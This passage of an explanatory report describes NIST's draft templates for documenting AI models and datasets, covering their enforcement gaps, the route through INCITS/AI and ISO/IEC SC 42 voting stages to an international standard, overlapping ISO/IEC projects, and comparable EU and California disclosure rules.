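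Stricter rules would not ensure that the entries are accurate. The draft recommends that they be correct, but no "shall" expressly requires it, and an assessor who sees only the finished record can check little more than whether the fields contain the right kind of information. Shen and colleagues call the difference between required and accurate disclosure an enforcement gap. Querying a model won't show outsiders whether the people in its training data consented, or whether the workers who labelled the data were paid what the developer reports. To check such claims, regulators would need complaints from people who know the facts or access to the data.

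Food labels, which inspired some early proposals for AI documentation, have had the same problem. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two federal agencies in charge of labels still abandoned random checks.

Shen and colleagues also describe a specification gap, in which a policy calls for the wrong kind of information for its goal. Someone who wants to know whether a developer used their name or photograph needs a way to search the training data, and Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires one. NIST's fields call for descriptions, so even a complete record wouldn't let that person find out unless a profile added a link to a search tool. A third gap lies between disclosing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands.

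A common format could still improve on AB 2013, which lets each developer choose how to present its summary. Shen and colleagues report that critics called California's earlier privacy disclosures, which also had no set format, "functionally useless". Under the NIST draft, readers would at least know where to find what a developer chose to publish.

Amironesei and Dunietz asked reviewers which designations to change and how each change would improve outcomes across different organisations and types of model. They encouraged reviewers to suggest specific replacement text and asked them to disclose any use of AI assistants in preparing their comments. The deadline was 16 September 2026, although ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) notes that later comments may still inform what NIST contributes to formal standards work. NIST describes the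 next revision as "possibly final".

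## How the draft is meant to become an international standard

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign of a final version of the draft, a submission to a standards body or an international project based on it. The formal process therefore still lies ahead. Three bodies have to make a decision before it can begin:

1. NIST decides that the text is finished and submits it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards.
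2. INCITS/AI decides whether to propose the text as a new project to SC 42, the subcommittee that writes AI standards for all sectors. SC 42 belongs jointly to ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations.
3. SC 42 decides whether to accept the project.

### From NIST to SC 42

NIST controls only the first decision. Until it submits the text, it can revise it again, cut contested parts or drop the project.

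INCITS/AI can then decline the text or ask for changes before proposing it. Business groups that failed to persuade NIST may be able to raise their objections again at this stage. For example, a committee member who shares the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to technical entries such as hyperparameters could ask to remove those entries, and NIST would have to argue for keeping them like any other participant.

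If INCITS/AI goes ahead, it fills in a proposal form and the countries that participate in SC 42 vote. The form used for ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* (2024) includes a warning that poorly justified proposals risk rejection. Voting on that proposal ran for 12 weeks, from 29 October 2024 to 22 January 2025. Under the rules in force until October 2026, a committee of SC 42's size could accept a project only if two-thirds of the participating countries that voted were in favour and at least five promised to provide experts. Since then, a proposal also has to fit the committee's business plan or include an explanation of why it doesn't, although a poor fit does not prevent approval (ISO, 2026).

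A complete draft should help, because proposals often come with much less. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) considered a proposal for a template to document the ethical implications of an AI application. The proposal consisted of a form and a draft outline. Germany and the United Kingdom objected, and Australia and Brazil abstained. Countries may be just as divided over NIST's templates, even if the text is polished.

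SC 42 could also turn the text into a technical report instead of a standard. Under the joint procedures (ISO/IEC, 2026), technical reports contain information but no requirements, so NIST's text would lose its required fields and nobody could claim conformity with it.

### Drafting and voting in SC 42

After SC 42 accepts a project, the text goes through five more stages. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from Norway's standards body, gives the usual length of each vote under the older rules:

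| Stage | Who has to agree | Length of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Countries participating in SC 42 | 12 weeks, or 8 |
| Preparatory | Experts in a working group | No formal vote |
| Committee | Countries participating in SC 42 | 8 weeks, or up to 16; SC 42 can skip this stage |
| Enquiry | All national standards bodies | 12 weeks, after 8 weeks for translation |
| Approval | All national standards bodies | 8 weeks; normally skipped |
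| Publication | No further decision on content | None |

ISO and IEC have since replaced those rules with their first common set of procedures. The new procedures have the same stages and took effect on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee that oversees SC 42.

The biggest changes to NIST's text would probably come in the preparatory stage, when a working group of experts can rewrite any part of it. They could make test results mandatory, delete the default profiles or replace the templates with their own. At the committee stage, countries comment on the result, and the experts revise it again.

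The main hurdle after that is the enquiry vote. Under the older rules, as ISO explains, a draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Votes from countries that took no part in the drafting count towards the second condition. Suppose 30 participating countries vote 24 to 6 in favour, which meets the first condition. If ten other countries then split evenly, 11 of the 40 votes are negative, or 27.5%, so the draft fails and goes back to SC 42 for more work.

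ISO's *New Work Item Proposal (NP)* form offers schedules of 18, 24 or 36 months. The schedule starts when the committee approves the project, and ISO may eventually cancel a project that misses its deadlines. Standard Norge describes a faster route in which a proposal goes straight to the enquiry vote, which takes as little as nine months. NIST's text might be complete enough for that route, but SC 42 would have to accept it almost unchanged.

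If SC 42 approved the project at the end of June 2027, which would be fairly quick from here, the standard would appear between the end of 2028 and mid-2030 on the normal schedules, or around March 2028 by the shortcut. By June 2027, 27 months would have passed since NIST launched the pilot, which was meant to save time. The shortcut would save at most the same amount of time, and only compared with the slowest schedule. With the shortcut, the pilot could still be slightly faster than a direct proposal to SC 42 in March 2025, which would also have taken time to write and get approved. On a normal schedule, the pilot would probably be slower, and its main benefit would be the wider range of people who commented.

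### What NIST gives up

In the 2025 outline, NIST expected to have "no greater influence" over the standard than a typical contributor to a national standards body. In the 2026 draft, Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST expects to "contribute heavily" but will be "just one voice among many". These statements are compatible because NIST can send experts, write comments and defend its choices in both committees without gaining extra votes.

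The United States has one vote in SC 42. ANSI, the American standards body, runs the subcommittee's secretariat, and ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. ISO/IEC JTC 1 identifies Diab as American. The secretariat and chair organise the work and are supposed to be neutral.

Partnership on AI, Consumers International and MLCommons have formal links with SC 42, so they can contribute to the work without belonging to a national delegation, but they cannot vote. MLCommons, an industry consortium, could help with the file format missing from NIST's draft because it developed Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets.

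NIST also does not expect to maintain the document after submitting it. SC 42 would decide when to update the standard, and ISO committees normally review a published standard every five years, which is slow for a list of facts about AI models. If SC 42 keeps the profiles, an industry group could add a new entry to its own profile without waiting for a revision of the standard.

Giving up control may also make the text harder to obtain, because NIST's draft is free to download and ISO charges for most of its standards. A small developer might therefore keep using the NIST version after SC 42 has changed the fields, which would leave two similar templates in use. NIST could reduce the confusion by marking its own version as superseded.

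### How the destination shaped the text

NIST wrote both versions for this route. The clauses follow the usual order of an ISO/IEC document, and the key verbs have their ISO/IEC meanings. "Can", for instance, means only that something is possible. Following these conventions should spare SC 42 some editing, but it also makes the text harder for newcomers, who might not realise that "should" leaves them free to do otherwise.

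Amironesei and Dunietz also borrow definitions from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. One is "AI model", which the standard defines as a "model used in an AI system". NIST added a note that excludes guardrail classifiers. SC 42 could delete or reword that note without changing the shared definition, so the dispute over guardrails may well return.

A final NIST version might use different terms from ISO/IEC 22989, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in non-statutory documents (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). A NIST draft on cyberattacks (2026) already uses the new term.

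The outline also suggested splitting the work into two standards, like ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002 on information security. ISO/IEC 27001 contains the requirements an organisation has to meet, and ISO/IEC 27002 explains the security measures in detail. For AI documentation, the first part would contain the templates and the second would explain how to fill in each field. The default profiles in the 2026 draft already provide some of that detail, but a second part could still explain things they don't, such as how thorough a risk analysis should be.

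### Related ISO/IEC standards

SC 42 already has a project, ISO/IEC 25623, that looks very similar to the half of NIST's proposal that covers models. It is meant to provide a "general description framework and elements of documentation" for machine-learning models, according to *Artificial intelligence — Machine learning (ML) model description framework*, a listing by Serbia's standards body, ISS. SC 42 registered the project on 29 April 2025, about a month after NIST launched the pilot, and the listing still showed it at that first step in May 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, places it in SC 42's working group on data.

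NIST chose its topics partly to avoid this kind of overlap. Its proposal goes further by covering datasets as well as models that do not use machine learning, and it focuses on what to tell the public. But SC 42 would have little reason to publish two competing lists of facts about models. It could merge NIST's model template into ISO/IEC 25623 and start a new project only for datasets, or ask NIST's supporters to contribute to the existing project. Either choice could preserve much of the content but split up the document and break the override rule that ties model records to dataset records.

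Another subcommittee, SC 32, is considering a standard for registering descriptions of AI models in databases. ISS's *Information technology--Metadata registries (MDR) — Part 36* records that voting on the proposal began on 23 June 2026. The standard could complement NIST's templates, which specify what to record but not how a database should store it. SC 32 and SC 42 would need to coordinate, or the same fact about a model could end up with two names.

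Several published standards also cover related topics. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, such as assigning responsibilities and assessing risks, and the outline refers readers to it for governance beyond documentation. An organisation can be certified under it without publishing a record of any particular model. Fernhill, the fictional maker of the repair-request model, could mention such a certificate in the governance field, but a housing association would still need the evaluation field to learn how often the model misses emergencies.

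ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that different people may need about an AI system, so a working group could use it to check NIST's fields for gaps. The ISO/IEC 5259 series explains how to measure and manage data quality. It could make the dataset entries easier to compare, because NIST asks creators to describe data quality without saying which measures to use.

### Official texts that ask for similar information

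The EU's Model Documentation Form is more closely tied to legal requirements than NIST's templates are. Although it is part of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, it helps developers meet documentation duties in the EU's AI Act that have applied to new models since August 2025. The form separates information for regulators from information for companies that build on the model, much as the Business Software Alliance wanted NIST to do. Developers don't have to publish the completed form. It also includes entries for the computing power and energy used in training, which NIST's training field doesn't list separately. A separate EU template covers the summary of training data that developers must make public.

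California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, is closer to NIST's proposal in one respect, because developers must publish the information on their websites. It covers only training data, so it leaves out test results and the model's intended uses. NIST's dataset profile has a place for much of what the law requires, including data sources, personal information and synthetic data. But AB 2013 also requires developers to state whether the data include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. NIST's nearest entries are for the licence and for anyone with rights in the dataset, and a developer could fill in both without stating whether the data include protected material.

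Neither law would apply to Fernhill's model, which only sorts messages and is neither general-purpose nor generative. The developer of Alder-8B, the model that Fernhill adapted, might have to comply with both. An international standard could cover both companies, but following it would not by itself satisfy either law.

The READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461), introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, would have NIST publish a documentation template itself. NIST could then choose the fields without the agreement of INCITS/AI or SC 42, and would presumably remain responsible for updates. However, other countries would have less reason to adopt a template they had no vote on. The bill lapses if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.
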